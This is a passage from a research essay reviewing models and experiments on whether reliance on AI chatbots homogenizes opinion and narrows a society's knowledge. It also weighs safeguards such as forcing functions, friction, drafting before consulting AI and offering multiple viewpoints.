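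Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. They call this reassuring. Losing half would be a disaster, but only the worst case comes close to it. The limit depends on each ranking being more likely than not to put any two applicants in the right order. If a shared algorithm systematically underrates some good applicants, the loss can be much larger.

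These results apply when people compete for the same few things, such as two shopkeepers asking a chatbot whom to hire. Two patients who ask it about the same medicine aren't competing, because one can take it without stopping the other from taking it.

### Sharing results too quickly

So far the evidence has been fixed, but people's beliefs also affect what evidence they collect. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) imagines four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one they already understand well. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favour the new treatment test it, and the other two keep working on the old one.

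Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests happen to count slightly against it. After everyone shares their results, the four probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again or discovers the mistake. In Zollman's example, the chance of this is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about the other test, she would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and kept testing the new treatment.

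Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers. When each researcher heard only from two neighbours, the group settled on the better treatment more often than when everyone heard from everyone, because misleading results from bad luck spread less widely. But it took longer, because good information also spread less widely.

The effect depends heavily on the simulation's settings. Zollman's treatments succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time, which makes them very hard to tell apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with other values and found that limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the treatments. When the question is easier, limiting communication only slows everyone down.

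An experiment with people, described by Stafford in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, suggests letting group members see one another's solutions only some of the time. People who always saw them explored too little, while those who saw them only every third round explored more on their own and could still copy a good solution when somebody found one. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many ways of improving teamwork also keep solutions varied for a while before the group agrees.

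A chatbot could shorten that period. If every doctor asked the same chatbot which treatment to use, and it always recommended the old one, nobody would learn more about the new one. Developers could avoid this by having the chatbot suggest a trial when the evidence was weak.

### Mill and the purpose of inquiry

Sourati and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill, whose case for diversity wasn't about votes or search. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain a part of the truth that the popular one lacks. He also argued that even if the opinion is false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view, which would apply even to a group that was right about everything.

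A chatbot can list arguments for a wide range of opinions about the high street in a few seconds, which may give one person much of the variety Mill wanted. Mill thought people should hear arguments from those who believe them, because an opponent's summary tends to be weak. Chatbots' summaries may be an exception, given how well chatbots persuade people when asked to. But chatbots are less likely to supply a point that nobody has written down, such as a wheelchair user's discovery that the proposed paving is hard to cross.

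Variety also has drawbacks. Hong and Page acknowledge that groups whose members have different backgrounds often have more conflict and less trust, and that people who see a problem very differently may not understand one another's solutions. They suggest hiring people who describe problems in similar ways but search for solutions differently. By that reasoning, AI could help the council if it made residents' letters clearer and more alike in style without changing their ideas.

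Another fair objection is that inquiry is supposed to end in agreement. Researchers compare two treatments, for example, so that doctors can stop using the worse one. Mill accepted this and expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, though he regretted losing the understanding that comes from having to defend them.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe how discussion can reduce the variety between people while increasing the variety within each of them. If the residents meet and share what they know, their votes will become more alike, but each will draw on more sources than before. If they copy a chatbot's verdict instead, their votes will also become more alike, but they won't learn any of the reasons for it.

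### When homogenization harms a group

These models suggest that homogenization will make a group less accurate when all of the following are true.

- Some answers are better than others, and the group doesn't yet know which.
- The group benefits from its members' differences, because they vote, build on one another's ideas, compete for the same options or gather new evidence.
- The members' mistakes coincide more than they used to.
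- The source they share isn't accurate enough to make up for this.

The question about the shops' takings meets the first two conditions. Whether to close the high street meets them only in part, because the answer also depends on how much residents value quiet streets or easy parking. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to a choice with no correct answer, but the town could lose its ability to debate the question.

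The third condition is the hardest to judge from existing research. Studies of writing measure how similar texts are, not whether the writers are wrong about the same things. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot was right or wrong at random, so it misled different people on different puzzles, whereas a real model with a blind spot would mislead most of its users on the same ones. A better experiment would give some groups a single chatbot, other groups several different ones and the rest none, then score each group's majority answers as well as its members' individual answers. Some of the questions would have to be ones that an unaided majority usually gets right, since otherwise there would be little accuracy to lose.

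## Modelling whether a society's knowledge narrows

The second half of step 5 is the claim that a society that reasoned worse after losing variety would find it difficult to notice and recover, for example by returning to books, asking one another and using chatbots less, because the process reinforces itself. Nobody can rerun a society's history without AI to test this, so most of the work consists of mathematical models and simulations.

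A formal model can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, and which assumptions matter most. It can show, for example, whether knowledge would keep shrinking or settle at a lower level, and whether removing the AI would restore it. It can't show that the assumptions are true. People who disagree about AI can often accept the same model but put different numbers into it.

### Cheap answers from the middle

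Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated a community whose members repeatedly choose between slow research and a quick answer from AI. For example, a resident who wants to know how the high street got its layout could spend a day in the county archive, where she might find anything, including an abandoned plan for a tram line. Or she could ask a chatbot and get the usual story in a minute.

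Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse covers both the knowledge that is actually available and the knowledge people think is available and worth having. Perceptions matter because an archive is of no use if nobody thinks of visiting it.

In the simulation, a bell-shaped curve stands for everything there is to know, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. Peterson uses the curve as a metaphor and doesn't claim that truth has this shape. In each round, 25 people choose among three options.

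- They can pay full price for a sample from anywhere on the curve.
- They can pay a discounted price for an AI sample, which always comes from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.
- They can do nothing.

The community's knowledge is a second curve, fitted to the 100 most recent samples. Peterson measures how far this public curve, *q*, is from the true one, *p*, by the Hellinger distance:

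H = √[½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx]

The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Each person earns a reward for moving the public curve closer to the truth. Someone whose sample cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.4 earns 0.1, multiplied by a personal factor that stands for ability or enthusiasm.

Nobody knows in advance what a sample will be worth, so people estimate its value from what samples of the same kind were worth in earlier rounds, and they gradually update their estimates. This lets the community correct itself. If everyone neglects the tails, samples from the tails become more valuable, and people who notice will pay for them.

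With no discount on AI, the public curve ended up 0.09 from the truth. A 20% discount raised the distance to 0.22, and a 50% discount to 0.40. Peterson describes the results with discounts as 2.3 and 3.2 times as far from the truth, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09. When people updated their estimates faster, they could make up for a larger discount.

These results depend on how much the AI leaves out. A cut at 0.75 standard deviations removes more than 40% of all the knowledge in the model. When Peterson moved the cut to two standard deviations, which removes about 5%, the AI did hardly any damage.

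The results also depend on what each generation inherits. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that the existing public curve covers the full range of possible knowledge, and the AI's limits shrink to match. When Peterson removed this feature, the community lost the tails once and then got no worse. So in this model, the loss compounds only if people come to believe that nothing lies beyond what they inherited.

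That can happen. Peterson suggests that scholars might have returned sooner to the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun if earlier scholars hadn't neglected the works of Aristarchus, who proposed it in the third century BCE. But the tram plan will still be in the archive after a generation of chatbot use, and one curious resident could find it. She would need a reason to look, and *Narrowing the Horizon* argues that people have less reason to look as AI becomes easier to use than alternatives such as libraries.

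### The study behind the "vicious cycle" headlines

In October 2026 the technology site TechRadar warned in a headline that a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse (Cawley, 2026, *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*). The story covered research by a team led by the University of Copenhagen, which had announced it a week earlier in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). The figures in the coverage match those of Wright and colleagues, who compared the range of claims in the output of 27 models with the range in the top pages of a Google search.

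That study measured what models produce and didn't follow any users, so it couldn't observe a cycle. It also found that the output of most model families had become more diverse over about three years. The coverage slightly overstated the gap between models and Google. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps* (2026) reported that even the best model gave nearly a fifth less varied information than Google. But Google's results were 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5's, so GPT-5's were about 16% less diverse than Google's.

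The study is more useful as a rough check on Peterson's assumption. If knowledge followed a normal curve, a cut at 0.75 standard deviations would reduce D, the effective number of equally common ideas, by about 64%. A 16% fall corresponds to a cut at about 1.95 standard deviations, close to where Peterson found hardly any damage.

This comparison favours AI, because Google's top pages don't contain everything there is to know and GPT-5 was the most diverse of the 27 models. The researchers also asked about each topic in 200 ways, whereas the resident will probably ask once. The answer she sees may therefore be much closer to Peterson's narrow sample than the full range of answers the model could have given her.

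### When AI advice replaces effort

Knowledge could also shrink because people stop producing it. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon fixing a rare bug in her system. If she posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, she also helps others who run into the same bug later. If an AI model fixes the bug for her in a minute, she has nothing to post.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses an economic model to study whether a society's knowledge narrows. In the model, a person needs two kinds of knowledge to succeed: general knowledge, which is the same for everyone, and knowledge of her own situation. A doctor, for instance, has to understand both diseases and her particular patient. Knowledge of the situation is worthless without general knowledge, but general knowledge can be useful on its own.

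Each person chooses how much effort, *e*, to make, at a cost of *e*^α/α. Her effort tells her about her own situation and, as a by-product, adds a little to general knowledge. The AI advises her only about her situation. Everyone's by-products are then pooled for the next generation, while some of the old knowledge goes out of date because the world changes. If X is the precision of general knowledge (the inverse of its variance), the next generation's precision X′ is given by

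1/X′ = 1/(X + kE) + Σ²

where E is everyone's total effort, *k* is how much each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes between generations.

A doctor who understands diseases gains more from examining her patient, so general knowledge encourages effort. AI advice discourages it by providing much of the information she would get from the examination. Her effort also adds to general knowledge, but she ignores this when deciding how hard to work because her own contribution is too small to affect her.

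The table shows where the model settles for one simple set of values: α = 2, kE = 50*e*, Σ² = 0.25, and a reward only for being right about both things. Without effort or AI, a person knows her own situation with a precision of 1, and each unit of effort adds 1.

| Precision of the AI's advice | Effort, compared with no AI | Right about the world | Right about own situation | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
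| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 92% | 72% | 66% |
| 2 | 23% | 85% | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 3% | 66% | 99% | 65% |
| 8 | under 1% | 44% | over 99% | 44% |

A moderately accurate AI helps, since people lose a little general knowledge but learn much more about their own situations. With a very accurate AI, people know almost everything about their own situations but understand the world too poorly to use that knowledge. This happens even though each person does what is best for themselves by letting the AI do the work. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy beyond which better advice makes everyone worse off in the long run.

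### When knowledge can't recover

Whether the loss is reversible depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, as measured by the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1). With an elasticity of 4, people reduce their effort by about 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%.

If the elasticity ε is below 4, general knowledge recovers once the AI is gone, however little of it is left. The table assumes an ε of 1, so even the society in its last row would return to the first row. If ε is above 4, a society falls into a trap when its general knowledge drops below a certain level, because people then have so little reason to make an effort that the knowledge is lost. More accurate AI raises that level, and beyond a critical accuracy the society falls into the trap however much general knowledge it starts with.

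The number 4 comes from the case where hardly any general knowledge is left. Halving that knowledge then cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter, because there is less to go out of date. At an elasticity of exactly 4, the effort people choose to make also falls to a quarter. Above 4, their effort falls further and is no longer enough to maintain the knowledge that remains.

An elasticity above 4 would be a very strong response, since halving the reward would cut effort by about 94%. But the threshold is lower if contributions to general knowledge fall faster than effort. For example, it is 2 if people who work half as hard contribute only a quarter as much because they stop writing things up.

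Acemoglu and colleagues also work out how a regulator could rescue a society that is heading into the trap. The regulator would block all of the AI's advice until general knowledge had recovered, then allow advice only up to the accuracy that is best in the long run. This works only if enough general knowledge is left for people to rebuild it without AI. Otherwise, even a permanent ban would not restore it.

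In this model, collapse means a society knows less, whereas in Peterson's it means a society knows a narrower range of things. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the authors' research centre at MIT, describes the stock of useful general knowledge gradually disappearing. This could happen without people becoming more alike, so the model supports the claim that recovery can be difficult but not the claim that AI makes people uniform.

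### Whether people would stop learning

Kallel and El Louadi appraised the model in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (July 2026). They object that social media presented a conditional result as a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. They also point out that the result depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured.

People probably vary a lot in how readily they let AI replace their own learning. Doctors and engineers keep learning partly because of licences, liability and professional pride, while someone who only wants to finish a task may stop as soon as a machine can do it. Acemoglu and colleagues use one elasticity for everybody, but Kallel and El Louadi argue that some fields could be in danger while others are safe.

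The best evidence that people have withdrawn effort comes from Stack Overflow. According to the appraisal, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports that expert contributors have also been leaving. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write fewer articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

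A decline on Stack Overflow may mean that programmers are still working things out, but in private chats and company documents that researchers can't see. It may also mean that they are spending the time they save on harder problems and publishing what they learn.

Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that get AI at different times and tracking how much their members contribute in public. They would separate people who contribute less from people who stop, since they expect the second group to matter more. They acknowledge that short-term and long-term responses may differ.

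Their proposal also defines elasticity as how strongly effort responds to the AI's accuracy, while the threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its reward, and the two can be very different. In the table, AI advice with a precision of 2 cuts effort by 77%, even though the elasticity of effort to its reward is only 1 and there is no trap. So a study could find that people had largely stopped making an effort without establishing whether the damage was permanent.

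The model's most distinctive prediction is easier to check. In a field that has passed the threshold, the AI's own recommendations should eventually get worse, because the AI also learns from what people know. Kallel and El Louadi say the prediction has failed if this doesn't happen over a long enough period. The test would be clearest in a field like programming, where people adopted AI early and wrong answers are fairly easy to spot.

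### Whether AI adds to general knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi's strongest objection is that the model lets AI use general knowledge but never create any. Their counterexample is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use.

Mathematics from 2026 strengthens the objection. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge made with Claude in November added to shared knowledge. It also established many other results that mathematicians had already shown would follow from the hypothesis. Unlike most of the knowledge in the model, a theorem doesn't go out of date.

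This refutes the assumption for mathematics, but Acemoglu and colleagues make it only in the main version of their model. In an extension, they let AI add general knowledge, and they name proof checking as a field where it can. A society then can't lose all its general knowledge, though it can still get stuck at a low level. But they fix the AI's contribution at a constant amount, so a better AI discourages human effort more without discovering anything more, whereas in mathematics better AI models have discovered more.

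An AI that adds even a little general knowledge can make a large difference. If the AI in the last row of the table also added a tenth as much general knowledge per generation as people did before they had AI, people would be right about both things 79% of the time instead of 44%. That is slightly better than with the moderately good AI in the second row.

How far this helps depends on whether AI can contribute in other fields. A computer can check a proof without new observations of the world, but finding out how closing a high street affects shops' takings requires a town to close one and record the takings. An AI model could design the study, but it could analyse the results only if a town tried the closure and published the figures. The objection is therefore convincing for fields where a machine can check the answer, but weaker for fields that depend on people observing things and reporting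 them.

General knowledge is valuable in the model because it helps people make sense of their own situations, but almost nobody understands this proof. Mathematicians can use the theorem but may not learn any new methods from its proof. We don't yet know whether such proofs will give mathematicians more or less reason to learn.

### Making AI worse on purpose

If very accurate advice does harm, a regulator could in principle make it less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues model this as adding random noise to the AI's recommendations. Kallel and El Louadi consider it impractical. They argue that no company wants to make its own product worse, that a country that reduced accuracy alone would fall behind, and that governments would struggle to agree on a measure of accuracy or check that others were complying. They accept that individual professions could set their own rules, as several already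 do for advice.

The model's results give another reason for doubt. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches 1/α times the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain. A trap exists only if α is below 1.25, so when there is a trap, the best accuracy is more than 80% of that threshold. A regulator that aimed for the best accuracy and overshot it by a quarter would cause a collapse.

The calculation also counts only the long run. Patients who got worse advice during a ban would not affect the result, because a temporary period has no weight in an average over an infinite future. The model also supports a less troubling remedy, getting better at sharing what people learn, which raises long-run welfare however accurate the AI is.

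### Models that learn from their own output

People often confuse knowledge collapse with model collapse, which happens to AI models rather than to people. Model collapse can occur when developers repeatedly train each new model on text from the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term, found that rare content disappears first and that the output later converges on something narrow and unlike the original. In an example that Peterson reproduces, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails by the ninth generation.

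A simple calculation shows why rare content disappears. A program draws 100 numbers from a normal curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 more from the new curve, and repeats. Each sample tends to miss the extremes, and the next curve can't restore them. If the program estimates the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by the number of data points, the variance shrinks by 1% per round on average, leaving about 37% after 100 rounds.

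*Simulating ‘tail Collapse’ in R* points out that developers don't train models this way, because they don't throw away all the human writing each time. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reports research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent the problem. Peterson cites mixed evidence, including a study in which a small amount of AI-generated data was enough to damage an image model.

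Preventing model collapse wouldn't necessarily prevent knowledge collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a paper on models that look up documents they wrote themselves, describes a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about its choices herself. A developer who filtered out AI-generated text would keep her article because a human wrote it, even though the model chose the films. The two problems can also occur separately. People might rely on a narrow set of answers from models that work well, or the models might deteriorate while libraries kept their full collections.

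Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether using several models instead of one reduces knowledge collapse. They took a fixed set of Wikipedia text and either trained one small model on all of it or divided it among 2, 4 or 16 copies of the model. Each model then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled each group's text, divided it equally among the group's models and trained them on it. They did this for ten rounds, testing each time how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

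The single model did best at first because it had seen the most data, but it lost its lead within about three rounds. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four did best. The group of 16 started badly but improved. With larger models, the group of 16 did best over ten rounds, so the problem may not go away as models grow. Replacing a tenth of the AI text with original text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed which number of models was best.

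Hodel and West's explanation is that a model learns little from its own output but can learn something from another model's if the two differ. The models in their experiment differed because each was trained on different text. The leading commercial models are mostly trained on the same internet text, so models from five companies may provide much less protection than the five models in the experiment did.

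Despite the paper's title, the experiment is about model collapse. It had no human users, and it measured how accurately models predict text, not how many ideas they express. The models were also tiny by current standards, and after the first round most of their training text came from one another. The result is a good reason to want models that differ, but it doesn't show how many different models a society needs.

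### Locking in a mistake

People and models might also keep confirming each other's beliefs. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that feedback between people and AI will eventually make a population converge on false beliefs that are hard to change.

Suppose residents want to know how many cars use the high street each day. One of them counts for an hour, estimates 800 and tells a chatbot. The developer trains the chatbot on users' conversations, including hers, and it later gives her a figure of about 800. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it is based partly on her own estimate. She becomes more confident and repeats the figure to the chatbot.

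In the model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same number. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

then the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. Otherwise it finds the truth. Above the threshold, confidence grows by a constant percentage in each round, while new car counts add only a constant amount of evidence. The counts soon stop mattering, and so lock-in is irreversible in this model.

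Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, because with 100 people both weights only need to be above 0.1. But they note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. If the AI simply averages what its users believe, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves, which some people do, but this is a much stronger condition. The theorem also doesn't measure how wrong the group will be. If the true figure were 800, a town that settled permanently on 801 would count as locked in.

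The researchers then simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which was given all their opinions. On all four topics, the copies' opinions converged near one end of the scale. It isn't clear that people's opinions would do the same, since the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, and 100 copies of one model may be unusually likely to agree.

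Their evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured how varied the concepts in people's messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the site switched to a new version of a model, the trend usually turned downwards. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of these declines were statistically significant.

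An update could have reduced variety without any feedback loop. If the new version was better at some tasks, people might have used it more for those and less for others. What people type into a chatbot also doesn't always reflect what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety fell. They suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments, which would be much more informative.

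### What still needs measuring

None of these studies has observed the whole process in a real society, but they identify the measurements that would show whether it is likely.

| Model | Main assumption | Threshold | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson | AI leaves out much of what there is to know, and each generation takes what it inherits for the whole | No exact threshold; hardly any damage when AI leaves out about 5% | How often people look beyond an AI answer that omits something important |
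| Acemoglu and colleagues | General knowledge comes mainly from human effort, which AI advice replaces | An elasticity of effort above 4 creates a trap, and above a critical AI accuracy collapse is certain | How strongly effort responds to its reward over many years, and how much general knowledge AI adds in each field |
| Hodel and West | Models train mostly on one another's output | No exact threshold; the best number of models rises with the number of rounds | How much new training text repeats AI answers, and how much the leading models differ |
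| Qiu and colleagues | People and AI treat each other's beliefs as independent evidence | (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1 | How much weight people give to AI's views, and how much training gives to theirs |

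## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

A safeguard that interrupts one step of the argument may not affect the others. If the resident who wrote to the council about the high street had checked every claim in her chatbot's paragraph, she would have kept more of her epistemic agency, but her letter might still have resembled her neighbours'. The table sorts the main proposals by the steps they could interrupt.

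| Steps | Safeguard | Who must act | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Prompts or obstacles before a user can accept an answer | Designers of AI tools | Time and annoyance | Short experiments with mixed results |
| 1–3 | Drafting before consulting AI | Users, schools and employers | Time | One large experiment, favourable when people have enough time |
| 1–3 | Tools that ask for reasons | Developers and schools | Impatient users leave | Some benefit for learning, often poor uptake |
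| 4 | Models that offer several viewpoints | Developers, or users who ask | Longer answers | Mostly tests of models, not people |
| 4 | Showing sources and disagreement | Developers | More to read | Mostly argument |
| 5 | Supporting people and institutions that produce and check knowledge | Governments, universities and other funders | Salaries, every year | Argument and formal models |

Hardly any of these studies lasted long enough to test step 3.

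### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and reason before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. Shaw and Nave gave people a reason to think by paying them for accuracy and telling them their mistakes. A forcing function instead requires people to perform the steps of reasoning, whether or not they are motivated to think.

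Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on 214 people who reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and the draft it produced from that plan. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through their group's prompt, then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

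One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. So the experiment gives some reason to prefer the assumptions prompt to the "what if" prompt, but little reason to think that either is better than no prompt.

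The paper's appendix conflicts with its main text, which reports the highest accuracy in the assumptions group. The appendix's statistical model estimates accuracy at 33% in that group and 52% in the control group. These figures may be error rates, with mistakes coded as successes, because the model also reverses the main text's finding that people were less accurate on the tasks with errors. If so, the prompt looks helpful, but the appendix's corrected comparison with the control group still isn't significant.

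Participants rated the combined prompts as the most helpful, but they didn't significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each prompt and the plain button, six preferred looking for assumptions and four preferred "what if". People's preferences are therefore a poor way to choose between forcing functions. GPT-4o also wrote both the plans and the multiple-choice options about assumptions, and a model that overlooks a problem in its plan may overlook it again when it writes questions about the plan.

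### When friction wastes effort

Designers can also add friction, which means deliberately making a tool slower or harder to use. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote answers of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with six that were harder to use, and with no AI. One of the harder chatbots replied only with questions. Another blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at once, and a third refused prompts shorter than 20 words.

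All six kinds of friction made people feel more ownership of what they wrote than the ordinary chatbot did. The chatbot that asked questions helped memory most. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's recall of their own text averaged about 0.78 with it and 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot. But people who wrote alone scored 0.88 and finished faster than people using any of the six. Someone who wants to remember and own a short opinion would therefore do better to write it alone. Better writing might have justified the extra time, but Chen and Gero didn't report whether the frictions improved it.

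Some of the participants' effort had nothing to do with the question. One participant got past the minimum length by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts. Such workarounds take effort, but they don't give anyone a reason to doubt the answer. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of obstacle from friction that makes a person weigh conflicting arguments. The distinction is sensible, but they haven't tested their proposal.

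### Drafting before consulting AI

Forming a view before consulting an AI model is a simpler safeguard that needs no new software. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to write a reasoned decision about a civic problem using a set of conflicting documents. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. The researchers scored the essays mainly on how many valid arguments they contained.

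| When participants could use AI | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Under time pressure, people who had to wait for the AI did worst. With 30 minutes, those who started without it did better on average, but the differences between individual groups weren't statistically significant. The stronger result is that the effect of when people got the AI depended on how much time they had. A rule that employees must always write a draft before using AI could therefore lead to worse work on a task due in ten minutes.

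When participants had enough time, those who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but wrote significantly less one-sided essays. They may have used the chatbot to find objections to a view they had already formed. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so people can't easily tell from experience which way of working suits them.

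Drafting first doesn't help with everything, either. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots made people write a tentative answer before it replied. It increased frustration the least, but it was the only one of the six that didn't improve recall.

### Tools that ask for reasons, and users who leave

The case for tools that ask users for reasons is strongest in education, where students are supposed to do the work themselves. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did better in practice but worse on a later exam. Fan (2026) recounts in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that another group had a version that gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127%, but their exam scores weren't detectably different from those of students without AI. The hints seem to have prevented the harm without detectably improving what students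 could do alone.

Questions without hints can leave beginners stuck. Fan also describes a trial with 329 students. Those who got direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with those who got only prompts to reflect. A mixture of the two worked best.

Students may also avoid a tool that questions them. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly gave 132 programming students one of four AI assistants. One assistant could see students' code but replied only with questions, and students thought it was the least helpful for finishing the tasks. In that group, 23% also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, though this difference could be due to chance. In an analysis of 500 conversations, *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that 49% ignored the AI's guidance and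 21% reworded their requests to get round it.

Students' impatience with guiding questions is sometimes reasonable. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that a guiding question may suit a student who is working through a difficulty but not one who has been stuck for hours. A teacher can notice this and step in. In a British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised an AI that drafted Socratic questions and overrode it when students lost patience. Students in the supervised AI group correctly answered 66% of first questions on the next topic, compared with 61% for students tutored by humans alone, but the margins of error overlap.

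People also differ in how much friction they enjoy. Some designers in *Drag or Traction* (2026) called it "liberating", while others found it only a hindrance. Friction seems most worthwhile when the user wants to keep the skill or judgement involved and the extra effort goes into the question itself. The resident might welcome a chatbot that asked her who would lose parking if the street closed, but she would be right to resent such questions when she just wanted the library's opening hours.

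### Getting different answers from AI

For step 4, developers could train models to represent several viewpoints. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes two ways to do this. A model can present a range of acceptable views, or it can reflect how preferences are spread across a population.

Suppose 70% of a town's residents want to close the high street and 30% don't. A model could give every resident both cases so that each can compare them, but residents may still converge if they accept whichever case comes first. Alternatively, a model could argue for closure in 70 conversations out of 100 and against it in the other 30. The town would then keep its disagreement even if everybody copied the answer, but each resident would hear only one side, chosen by chance. Presenting both cases does more for epistemic agency, while varying the answer does more for diversity when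 people have already lost that agency. Either approach could leave out a minority too small for the developer to notice.

Users can also ask for alternatives themselves in a sentence. Asking what the strongest opponent would say is probably better than asking for something original. Schaeffer and colleagues tried asking for originality, and it hardly raised the effective number of ideas.

People can give different reasons for the same position, so diverse reasons don't guarantee diverse positions. Suppose half the residents favour closure because of air quality and half oppose it because of parking. There are two equally common reasons and two equally common positions, so D, the effective number, is 2 for each. Then everyone starts using a chatbot whose answers favour closure but give varying reasons. All the residents now support closure, with a quarter each citing air quality, safety, cafés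 and quiet evenings. D for reasons has doubled to 4, while D for positions has fallen to 1. A council that counted only reasons would conclude that the debate had become more diverse.

Xu and colleagues propose showing users a debate between several AI models, with one playing devil's advocate, instead of merging their answers into one. They warn that a debate between nearly identical models would be only a pretence. For example, a debate between two copies of one model might cover how wide new pavements should be but never whether disabled residents could still reach the pharmacy.

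### Showing where an answer comes from

Gutoreva and colleagues want AI systems to give justifications, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests visual markers that would distinguish, for example, a peer-reviewed consensus from a summary of blogs. Users could then give less weight to the weaker sources.

Displaying sources doesn't ensure that anyone weighs them. In an experiment by Zhi and colleagues, participants worked from documents of varying trustworthiness. Given 30 minutes, those who had AI throughout judged trustworthiness correctly 34% of the time, compared with 44% for those without AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* also cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, because simply seeing an explanation reassured them. Ten links can be just as reassuring when they all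 repeat one press release, so a useful display would have to show which sources are independent.

### What developers ask of their models

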